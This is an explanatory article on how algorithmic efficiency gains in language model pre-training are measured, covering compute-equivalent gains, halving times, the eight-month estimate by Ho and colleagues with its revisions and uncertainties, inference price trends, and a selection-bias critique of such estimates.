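# Algorithmic Efficiency Gains in Language Models: How They Are Measured and Whether They Will Last

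## What it means for training to become more efficient

Developers train a language model by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until it predicts text well. This takes a vast amount of arithmetic, but the amount needed to reach any fixed standard of prediction has been falling for years as researchers find better network designs, training methods and training text. This trend is usually called algorithmic progress, a slightly misleading name because it includes improvements in the text as well as in the algorithms. The best-known estimate of its speed, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Several terms in that estimate must be defined before anyone can judge whether it is true.

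### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pre-training is the stage in which the model learns to predict text. A computer runs the model over an enormous body of writing and repeatedly nudges its parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten, its loss would be ln 10, or about 2.3, and its perplexity would be 10. A lower loss means better predictions. Some papers report perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same quantity.

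Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6ND FLOP. For each parameter and token, making the prediction takes about two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This count is useful here because faster or cheaper chips don't change it.

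Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Ho and colleagues start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data. Researchers call such a fitted formula a scaling law. For any compute budget, some split between parameters and data gives the lowest loss. Subtracting E from that lowest loss and plotting the result against compute, with both axes logarithmic, gives points close to a straight line.

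Reducible loss falls slowly as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a scaling exponent of 0.093 for small transformers, the network design behind almost all current language models. At that exponent, ten times more compute removes only about 19 per cent of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 1,700 times more compute. A new method that cuts the reducible loss by 10 per cent at every scale therefore lowers the loss as much as tripling the compute would. Small measurement errors also have large effects, since a 5 per cent error in the reducible loss throws off the estimated compute saving by a factor of about 1.7.

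### The compute-equivalent gain

If loss is plotted against compute for an old training method and a new one, the horizontal distance between the curves at any chosen loss is the compute saved. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, named this saving the compute-equivalent gain and set out how to calculate it. Researchers train one model with each method, using compute C both times, and measure the performance of both. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new method's result. The gain is C′/C. Both methods have to use their compute optimally, since otherwise the gain would include compute wasted by a badly proportioned baseline.

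Davidson and colleagues studied additions made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Benchmarks report improvements in units that can't be compared, so the team expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Often they could find only a lower bound. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times more training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20 times. The gain can depend greatly on the test. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, they estimated a gain of more than 3,900 times on instruction following and found none on many other language benchmarks. Most work on training efficiency avoids this problem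 by using loss, which is general but less informative about what a model is good for.

In the simplest case, a new method's curve runs parallel to the old one, so the saving is the same at every loss and one number describes it. If the new curve is steeper, the saving grows as the loss falls. The table shows both cases with invented figures, in FLOP.

| Loss reached | Old method | New method, parallel curve | Gain | New method, steeper curve | Gain |
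|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
| Middle | 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 4 | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| Low | 10²² | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 4 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 50 |

Suppose the reducible loss is $kC^{-a}$ under the old method and $k'C^{-a'}$ under the new one. If the exponents a and a′ are equal, the gain is $(k/k')^{1/a}$, a constant that does not depend on compute. If a′ is larger, the gain is that constant multiplied by $C^{a'/a-1}$, where C is the compute of the new run, so it rises without limit as C grows.

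The steeper method's gain therefore depends on the loss at which it is measured, and "ten times more efficient" is true at only one loss. Real methods can behave this way. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The gain at a given amount of compute can also depend on whether the old or the new method uses that amount. Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's compute and ask how much the old one would need to match it. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, fixing the old method's compute and asking how much less the new one would need. Both approaches give the same answer when the curves are parallel, but not with the steeper curve in the table. For that curve, the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP is 10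 if the old method uses that much compute and about 34 if the new one does.

A steeper curve can also cross the one it is compared with. If the table is extended to smaller runs, the gain drops below one a little above 10¹⁷ FLOP, and below that point the new method is worse than the old. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) compares this to ordinary algorithms, where one whose running time is a large constant times the problem size can be slower on small problems than one whose running time grows with the square of the size. The paper cites an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer the same compute as an image-recognition network from 1989, and the transformer did badly.

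### Halving time and effective compute

The halving time turns a gain into a speed. It is the time in which the training compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. A halving time of T months is the same as an annual gain of

$$2^{12/T}$$

so eight months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.83 times a year. Nine months gives 2.5 times and sixteen months gives 1.7 times. In the other direction, a gain of 3 times a year is a halving time of about seven and a half months, and 10 times a year is about three and a half.

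Seemingly small differences in halving time compound into very large differences in efficiency. Over ten years, efficiency increases by a factor of about 33,000 if the halving time is eight months, but only about 180 if it is sixteen months.

A method that needs a quarter of the compute can save a developer three quarters of the budget, or let the developer spend the whole budget on a better model. Effective compute measures the second option by multiplying training compute by the compute-equivalent gain over a chosen starting point. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they had measured a 25-fold improvement in training efficiency over the same years, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold.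 In other words, a developer who only scaled up the methods of 2012, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of 2012 to reach the results of 2018. They called this part of their work speculative, understandably, since nobody has ever run a 2012-style model at that scale.

The multiplication is also valid only if the curves are parallel. If the efficiency gain depends on the size of the training run, buying more chips raises both factors, and part of the apparent improvement in methods comes from spending more. Distillation is another problem for this calculation, according to a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model performs far better than its own training compute would suggest.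 The compute that went into the large model usually isn't counted, so the small model looks very efficient. But developers cannot use distillation to improve the largest models, because there is no larger model to learn from.

### Where the method came from

Researchers first measured these gains in image classification. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did so well on ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into categories, that it set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, took AlexNet's accuracy as a fixed target, which meant that the right answer had to be among a model's top five guesses 79.1 per cent of the time. They took open-source versions of later networks, retrained most of them under nearly uniform settings, and recorded how much compute each had used when it first reached the target. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less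 compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet, some years later, about 25 times less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, 44 times less. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months over seven years, while hardware on the old Moore's law trend would have improved 11-fold in that time.

The figure of 44 depends on how the comparison was set up. Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) smoothly during training instead of in the standard steps, and this change often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by two to four times. AlexNet had also nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its training had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. However, their version of AlexNet had a better starting configuration than the original, which makes the measured gain smaller. The approach also can't measure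 the progress that AlexNet itself represented, because no earlier system had reached the target accuracy. Progress looked much faster in machine translation, where the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, though they had only a few data points there.

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results for a large set of ImageNet models, without retraining any of them. They collected each model's accuracy, estimated training compute, dataset size and year, and fitted a statistical model in which accuracy improves with compute, data and time. They measured a year's efficiency gain as the multiple of compute that would raise predicted accuracy as much as one more year does, and calculated the halving time from that multiple. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of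 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference to AlexNet's accuracy being a low target. Early networks could reach it with somewhat more compute, so later networks' ability to reach it with less counts as only a small algorithmic gain. At a much higher target, early networks might need almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the improvement counts as algorithmic. They estimate that the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy to 0.67 months at 88 per cent. (These figures use a stricter test, which counts only the model's first guess and on which AlexNet scores about 63 per cent.) This is a serious problem for any single halving time, but it probably isn't the whole reason for the gap between the two studies. Even near AlexNet's own accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate progress about twice as fast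 as Hernandez and Brown found by retraining. Ho and colleagues later applied the statistical approach to language models.

### Training efficiency is not the price of use

The price customers pay to run a model is separate from the cost of producing one, and has been falling much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of the cheapest way to get a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

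The 13-fold yearly fall in prices partly reflects cheaper hardware and competition, so the halving time it implies, a little over three months, is not a measure of algorithmic progress. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until rivals catch up. Prices also depend on the size of the model. A LessWrong post, *observations about llm inference pricing*, compared nine openly available models offered by many companies and found that size was a good predictor of the lowest price.

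In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes for the period from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year overall on the benchmarks they used. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, which leaves little room for a markup. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year.

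That is close to the 2.83-fold figure that corresponds to an eight-month halving, but it does not confirm that rate, because the remainder still reflects the compute needed to run a model, not to train one. The two can move in opposite directions. Under the scaling law above, a developer can reach the same loss with a smaller model by adding training data. The smaller model takes less compute to run, but if the original split between parameters and data minimized training compute, it takes more compute to train.

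## How the eight-month halving time was estimated

The eight-month figure covers only pre-training. Ho and colleagues collected test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023, without running any training experiments themselves. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and its publication date, then calculated the halving time from the fitted coefficients. They posted the work as a preprint in March 2024 and published a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Both versions give a headline figure of eight months, but they differ in other ways.

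### The data

Comparing language models across a decade requires tests that stayed in use for years. Ho and colleagues chose Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with a small and a large version that share the same test text. They gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran the tests themselves on 25 of the models. About 231 models had everything the formula needs: a perplexity score, a publication date, a parameter count and the size of the training dataset. These models span more than eight orders of magnitude in training compute, but few date from before 2017. Among them, 103 were transformers, and most of the others were LSTMs and similar recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time.

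The team left out distilled models, compressed models and models that look up text while making predictions, because size and data affect their loss differently than they do for other models. They also used at most three models per paper in the main analysis. Otherwise a paper such as the one on OPT, a family of openly available models with 14 entries, would have counted too heavily.

Researchers can use the same test and still get different perplexity scores. Splitting words into pieces, instead of treating each word as one token, can lower perplexity by about 30 per cent. Differences in how researchers clean the test text can change it by about 10 per cent. One group lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59 by adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to its training data.

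The fitted formula implies that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent. Ho and colleagues argue that test procedures can't plausibly have improved scores by that much every year. This is a reasonable argument against gradual drift, but a single lasting change in procedure that lowered perplexity by 30 per cent would have the same effect as more than three years of progress at that rate. They accept that the switch to word pieces, around the time of the first GPT model, may have exaggerated the gains. But when they added a term for vocabulary size to the formula, the halving time barely changed, at 8.0 months.

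In the revised version, Ho and colleagues also checked what text each model was trained on. Roughly 13 per cent had been trained on the test text, which should inflate their scores. When they kept only the 85 per cent trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, the halving time fell from 6.1 months to 5.7, so training on test text doesn't seem to drive the result.

### A scaling law that includes the date

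To bring algorithmic progress into the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, Ho and colleagues replace the parameters N and training tokens D with effective parameters and effective data:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here Y is the publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference year. If β′ were 0.7, for example, effective data would double every year, so a model published a year after another could reach the same data term in the loss with half as much text. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives

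$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_{\text{param}}}}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta_{\text{data}}}}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}$$

where α_year is α′ multiplied by α_param, and β_year is β′ multiplied by β_data. Each error term therefore shrinks by a fixed proportion every year, whatever the size of the model and whoever trained it.

Comparing two language models with the same N and D but different dates would show the effect of time directly, but such pairs are rare. The fit therefore uses all the models at once to estimate how much of the fall in loss came from larger N and D. Any remaining variation with date is treated as progress.

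In the version that Ho and colleagues prefer, A and B differ between the benchmarks, since some text is harder to predict. The irreducible loss E is set to zero, because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. When they tested this choice by estimating E as well, they got a halving time of 8.8 months, close to their main estimate. But this second fit also put E at almost exactly zero, whereas Gundlach and colleagues subtract an irreducible loss of 1.9 in their own experiments, which use different text. The test is therefore weak evidence about the halving time that a formula with a realistic irreducible loss would give.

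### From coefficients to a halving time

Effective data doubles when $e^{\beta' T}$ equals 2, and the same reasoning applies to effective parameters. The two doubling times are

$$T_D = \frac{\beta_{\text{data}}}{\beta_{\text{year}}}\ln 2, \qquad T_N = \frac{\alpha_{\text{param}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}}\ln 2$$

Training compute is about 6ND, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Its doubling time, which is also the halving time of the compute needed for a fixed loss, is

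$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N}+\frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

In the preprint, α_year is 0.004 and α_param is 0.068, so effective parameters grow at a rate of about 0.06 a year. β_year is 0.036 and β_data is 0.040, so effective data grows at a rate of 0.90 a year. The two rates add up to 0.96, so the halving time is ln 2 divided by 0.96, which is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues also refitted the formula to 100 resampled versions of the dataset, a technique called bootstrapping, and report a median of 8.4 months.

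Nearly all the measured progress in this calculation comes from the data term. According to the fit, newer methods got much more out of the same amount of text but hardly any more out of the same number of parameters. This split is unreliable because neither α_year nor β_year differs significantly from zero by itself, and when one comes out higher in a resampled dataset, the other tends to come out lower. Their combined effect on compute is estimated much more precisely.

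The fitted exponents are also so small that doubling the training compute and dividing it optimally between parameters and data lowers the loss by only about 1.7 per cent. Estimating the halving time therefore requires detecting an improvement of that size every eight months or so, among models that differ in many other ways.

Hoffmann and colleagues had found exponents of around 0.3, several times larger than those Ho and colleagues fitted. Ho and colleagues think the difference may come from the range of their data. About 80 per cent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In that range, Hoffmann's scaling law has a similar slope to an earlier one by Kaplan and colleagues, which had a much smaller exponent. Each doubling time is an exponent divided by a time coefficient, so if the fitted exponents are too low and the time coefficients are right, the doubling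 times will be too short and progress will look faster than it was.

### Choosing among ninety specifications

Ho and colleagues chose their preferred formula from 15 versions, which differed in whether progress affected parameters, data or both, which coefficients varied between benchmarks, and whether the scaling exponents could change. They fitted each version with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero to prevent overfitting), giving 90 specifications in total.

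The researchers compared the candidate formulas by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each formula, they removed one language model from the dataset, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing model's loss. They repeated this for every model and averaged the squared errors. The lowest average was 0.0485, from a formula that allowed a different rate of progress on each benchmark. They chose a formula with a single rate because it was simpler and its average was nearly the same, at 0.0486.

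The preferred formula explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the losses it had to predict. Its typical error was still about 0.22 in loss, which is equivalent to about 25 per cent in perplexity, or more than two years of algorithmic progress. Errors of that size can average out over a couple of hundred models, but the formula is a poor guide to whether any particular model was unusually efficient for its time.

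Including the date improves the predictions. Formulas with no algorithmic progress had squared errors of at least 0.063, about 30 per cent higher than the preferred formula's. The kind of progress is much harder to determine. A formula in which only the scaling exponents changed over time did about as badly as one with no progress, and Ho and colleagues concluded that such changes had been small. But a formula that allowed both kinds of progress predicted the models left out of the fit as well as the preferred one did.

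The corrected data weaken the case for the preferred formula. In the revised paper, Ho and colleagues still write that it outperforms the three formulas with varying exponents, but two of those three have lower errors in their new table. The formula that gives transformers their own exponents has an error of 0.0438, compared with 0.0468 for the preferred one, and the formula that allows both kinds of progress also does slightly better. If the exponents differ, no single halving time applies to training runs of every size.

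Cross-validation also can't show whether a formula correctly separates the effect of scale from that of algorithmic progress, because a formula can predict well and still get the split wrong. The team rejected a simpler formula on other grounds. That formula contained only total compute and the date, and it gave halving times of one to five months. It treats a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens as equal to a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, since both use the same compute.

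### How stable the result is

The preprint's preferred specification gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the estimates from the ten specifications with the lowest prediction errors gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method. They picked a well-known model, found later models with about the same perplexity, and measured how quickly the compute needed to reach that perplexity fell. The halving time was 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2, 6.9 at the level of Gopher, a large DeepMind model, and 14.9 at the level of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The method depends heavily on the chosen level and uses only a few models at each, so they didn't rely on it. In the revised version they give results for only two levels, 11.7 and 16.6 months, both much longer than the 6.1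 months from their preferred formula.

The estimate can also change a lot depending on how the team counts training data. Some developers train on the same text many times, and a few papers in the dataset report 100 to 1,000 passes. The main analysis counts each text once. When the team counted every token the model saw, including repeats, the preprint's estimate became 3.5 months if they dropped the models with an unknown number of passes, and 9.1 months if they assumed a single pass for those models. After the data corrections, these estimates were 3.0 and 1.7 months, and the interval for the second included negative values, which would mean that efficiency had got worse. Counting repeated text in full is a poor choice, because a model learns less from each further pass.

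To check whether progress had sped up or slowed down, the researchers also let the rate differ before and after a chosen year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was only slight for other cut-off years between 2016 and 2020. With so few early models, the test could easily miss a moderate change in pace.

### How much came from scale, and how much from the transformer

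The same formula can estimate how much of the improvement in performance came from scale and how much from methods. Four quantities in the formula change between an early model and a later one: parameters, data, parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Changing them one at a time shows how much each lowers the predicted perplexity, but the amounts depend on the order. Ho and colleagues therefore averaged each quantity's contribution over every possible order, which gives what game theorists call its Shapley value.

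By this measure, larger models and datasets account for 60 to 95 per cent of the gains, and better methods for the rest, depending on which two models are compared. Methods account for about 41 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 5 per cent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2 in 2019. This is partly because the formula assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, so they can contribute little in one year, while developers increased scale enormously in that year. The low share for GPT-2 is therefore not evidence that research had slowed.

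To estimate the contribution of the transformer, the team added a factor that multiplies both error terms whenever a model is a transformer. The fitted factor lowers the loss by 4.6 per cent, which is equivalent to 7.2 times more compute (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about two years of progress at the average rate. The interval is wide because loss falls so slowly with compute. The formula also makes the transformer's gain almost the same at every scale (6.6 times at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 times at 10²⁵), so it could not have shown a benefit that grows strongly with the size of the training run.

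The researchers also separately estimated the compute saved by Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, and the method is named after the model they used to demonstrate this. In the preprint, the compute saving ranges from 1.75 times for a model the size of GPT-2 to 4 times for one the size of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, described this as 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. In the revised version, the saving is only 1.25 to 1.6 times, or about two to five months of progress at a halving time of 7.5 months.

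### Why the interval widened

In the preprint's abstract, the halving time has a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 14 months. In the NeurIPS abstract, Ho and colleagues give about 2 to 22 months, at only 90 per cent confidence. A lower confidence level should narrow the interval, so the uncertainty grew by more than these figures suggest.

| Quantity | Preprint, with 95% interval | NeurIPS version, with 90% interval |
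|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3–11.3) |
| Halving time, several formulas pooled | 7.8 months (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7–22.5) |
| Gain from the transformer | 7.2 times (3.3–45.7) | 9.6 times (4.3–34.5) |

Much of the apparent change in the interval comes from quoting a different row of the table. The preprint's 5 to 14 months covers only the preferred formula, while the published abstract's 2 to 22 months pools several formulas. The preprint also reported a wider pooled interval, but not in its abstract.

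The estimates themselves also changed, for two reasons that Ho and colleagues give in an appendix. First, they rechecked the dataset and corrected errors, which moved the results but kept them within the original uncertainty. Second, they changed how they pooled the formulas. The preprint used the ten best of the 90 specifications, but the table of errors shows that these came from only five of the 15 formulas, some counted two or three times at different regularisation strengths. The revision used each formula once, at its best regularisation strength, which captured more of the disagreement between formulas. The pooled 95 per cent interval widened from 1.5–17.6 months to 0.9–24.6 months.

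The wider interval is the better guide, because nobody knows which formula is right and the leading ones have nearly the same prediction errors. Its fast end, a halving time of 1.7 months, is hard to believe because it would mean efficiency gains of more than 100-fold a year. Ho and colleagues are also sceptical of such rates, which they attribute to noisy and limited data.

The revision was incomplete. The published paper's summary still gives the preprint's interval for the transformer's gain, 3 to 46 times.

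### What the 22,000-fold figure means

The most quoted number from the work, after the eight months, is that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth about 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues got it by extending the estimated halving time over the whole period, and they call the extrapolation naive. Because the calculation compounds the rate, uncertainty about the halving time becomes enormous uncertainty about the total. Over exactly nine years the gains would be:

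| Halving time | Where the value comes from | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Fast end, NeurIPS abstract | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 5 months | Fast end, preprint abstract | 3.2 million |
| 7.5 months | Pooled estimate, NeurIPS version | 22,000 |
| 8.4 months | Preferred formula, preprint | 7,400 |
| 14 months | Slow end, preprint abstract | 210 |
| 22 months | Slow end, NeurIPS abstract | 30 |

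Even the preprint's narrower interval allows anything from about 210-fold to more than 3 million-fold, so the figure of 22,000 is less precise than it looks. Lengthening the halving time from 7.5 months to 8.4, a small change next to either interval, cuts the total by two thirds.

The starting date also causes confusion. The dataset begins in 2012, but Ho and colleagues count the 22,000-fold gain from 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute they knew. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same total for 2012 to 2023, together with an eight-month halving time. Those figures are inconsistent, because halving every eight months for eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, while a 22,000-fold gain over that period would mean a halving time of a little over nine months. This affects any comparison of the total with the gains from individual innovations, such as those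 Gundlach and colleagues measured by removing innovations one by one.

Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving directly, and Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their dataset shows even a 10,000-fold one. Observing the full saving would take a model built with 2014 methods and 22,000 times the compute of an equally capable modern model, and nobody was training on that scale in 2014. The total instead combines many smaller gains, measured on models of different sizes in different years. If some old innovations stopped helping as models grew, or some new ones help only large models, these gains can't simply be multiplied together. For the same reason, the researchers warn against concluding that a tiny model trained with every modern method could now match a much larger one from the past.

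With that caution, they compare the algorithmic gain with the growth in physical compute, which they estimate at about a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute since 2014. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute contributes somewhat more than half of that increase.

### What the data cannot separate

A more basic problem than noise is that later models in the dataset usually had both more compute and newer methods, so the fit has trouble separating their effects on loss. A larger dataset with the same pattern would help only a little. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that such estimates could also be biased, because developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

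The fit cannot separate better algorithms from better text either. If a newer model needs half as many tokens to reach the same loss, it may learn more from each token because of a better training method, or its developers may have chosen more useful tokens. Both appear as growth in effective data, which accounts for nearly all the measured progress in the preferred formula. The measured progress also includes gains from longer contexts, which help a model predict the next token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60 per cent of the reduction from algorithmic progress.

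The shape of the formula is another concern. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their scaling law only to dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, but more than half of the models in the dataset are not transformers. Ho and colleagues reply that recurrent networks also improve predictably with scale and that many different formulas gave similar halving times. Their separate check of the non-transformers was inconclusive. The central estimate was 8.8 months, very close to the main result, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so we can't establish from these models alone that there was any progress.

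*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds a similar rate from a different kind of data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The paper divides the growth rate of this length by the length's sensitivity to compute, then subtracts the growth rate of compute. The remainder is algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year, or a halving time of 6.6 months. Unlike the estimate from Ho and colleagues, this one includes post-training. However, the sensitivity to compute comes from only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. The agreement between the two estimates is also limited support for either, because the published interval of 2 to 22 months corresponds to rates from about 64 down to 1.5 times a year.

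Ho has since become more critical of this approach. The formula treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he calls that assumption "clearly false", since some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. His best guess there is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, a halving time of 3.6 months, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold. That guess covers post-training as well as pre-training, and he says it might change from one day to the next.

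## Separating better algorithms from bigger training runs

Suppose the developers with the most compute also have the best methods. Their models do well for both reasons, but a dataset of published models records the size of each training run but not the quality of the methods. A regression on compute and date then attributes the benefit of good methods to scale and gets the rate of progress wrong. This is omitted-variable bias, which arises when a factor that affects the outcome is left out of a regression and tends to rise or fall with one that is included.

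Ho and colleagues ruled this problem out by assuming that developers have equal methods. Whitfill dropped that assumption and worked out the effect on their estimate.

### What happens when developers differ

Whitfill keeps the idea of effective data but adds a term ε for how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average at that date:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{p(Y-Y_0)+\varepsilon}$$

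Here p is the yearly growth rate of data efficiency (β′ in the original formula), which is what researchers want to know. The term ε averages zero and has no trend of its own. Whitfill does the same for parameters, but to keep the algebra short he then assumes unlimited parameters and no irreducible loss, which leaves only the data term. In logarithms, with β as the data exponent, the loss is

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta p\,(Y-Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

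Nobody can observe ε, so the regression leaves out the last term. If models with more data also tend to have better methods than others of the same date, doubling the data appears to lower the loss by more than it really does. With enough models, the estimated exponent settles at

$$\hat\beta = \beta(1+\lambda), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ln D, \varepsilon)}{V}$$

V is the variance in ln D left after removing its time trend, so λ measures how strongly good methods are associated with large datasets among models of the same date.

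The error in β carries over to p. If datasets grow at a rate g, the log of the loss falls by β(p + g) in an average year, and no choice of exponent changes that total. The regression subtracts the part due to larger datasets, which it puts at $\hat\beta g$, and divides the remainder by $\hat\beta$. Whitfill's result then comes to

$$\hat p = \frac{p+g}{1+\lambda} - g$$

The estimate is right if λ is zero, too low if λ is positive and too high if λ is negative. This assumes that λ is above −1, that datasets have been growing, that more data helps and that methods have been improving. So if the developers with the most data have the best methods, progress has been faster than the regression estimate.

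Whitfill gives reasons why λ could be positive or negative. A company that is good at gathering data is probably good at other parts of the work too, which would make λ positive. But a company with much better methods than its rivals can release the leading model after a modest training run and has little reason to pay for a bigger one, which would make λ negative.

The table shows both cases with invented figures. Two developers each release one model a year for two years. The larger developer uses four times as much text as the smaller, and both double their datasets in the second year. Methods become twice as good every year, and each doubling of effective data lowers the loss by 10 per cent.

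| Year | Developer | Training text (billion tokens) | Loss if the larger developer's methods are twice as good | Loss if the smaller developer's methods are twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smaller | 10 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 1 | Larger | 40 | 2.92 | 3.24 |
| 2 | Smaller | 20 | 3.24 | 2.92 |
| 2 | Larger | 80 | 2.36 | 2.62 |

When the larger developer has the better methods, it uses four times the text and has a 27 per cent lower loss, so each doubling of text seems to lower the loss by about 15 per cent instead of 10. Each developer's loss falls by 19 per cent between the years. Doubling the text seems to explain most of that fall, and the rest looks like slow progress in methods that halves the text needed for a fixed loss every three years.

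When the smaller developer has the better methods, four times the text lowers the loss by only 10 per cent. More text then seems almost useless, so the regression attributes nearly all the yearly improvement to better methods and estimates that the text needed halves every four months. In both cases, the true halving time is one year, and the regression fits all four models perfectly even though it gets the rate wrong.

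### How large the bias could be

Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. He set the true growth rate at 45 per cent a year and varied the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods. The regression's average estimate was 16.5 per cent a year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93 per cent at −0.5. He warns against taking these numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

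He also made a rough estimate by comparing the regression's data exponent, about 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 from experiments. The experiments are free of this bias because they use the same methods for every model. Dividing the same time coefficient by 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes estimated progress about nine times slower, so an eight-month halving time would become six years, or a gain of about 12 per cent a year. Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

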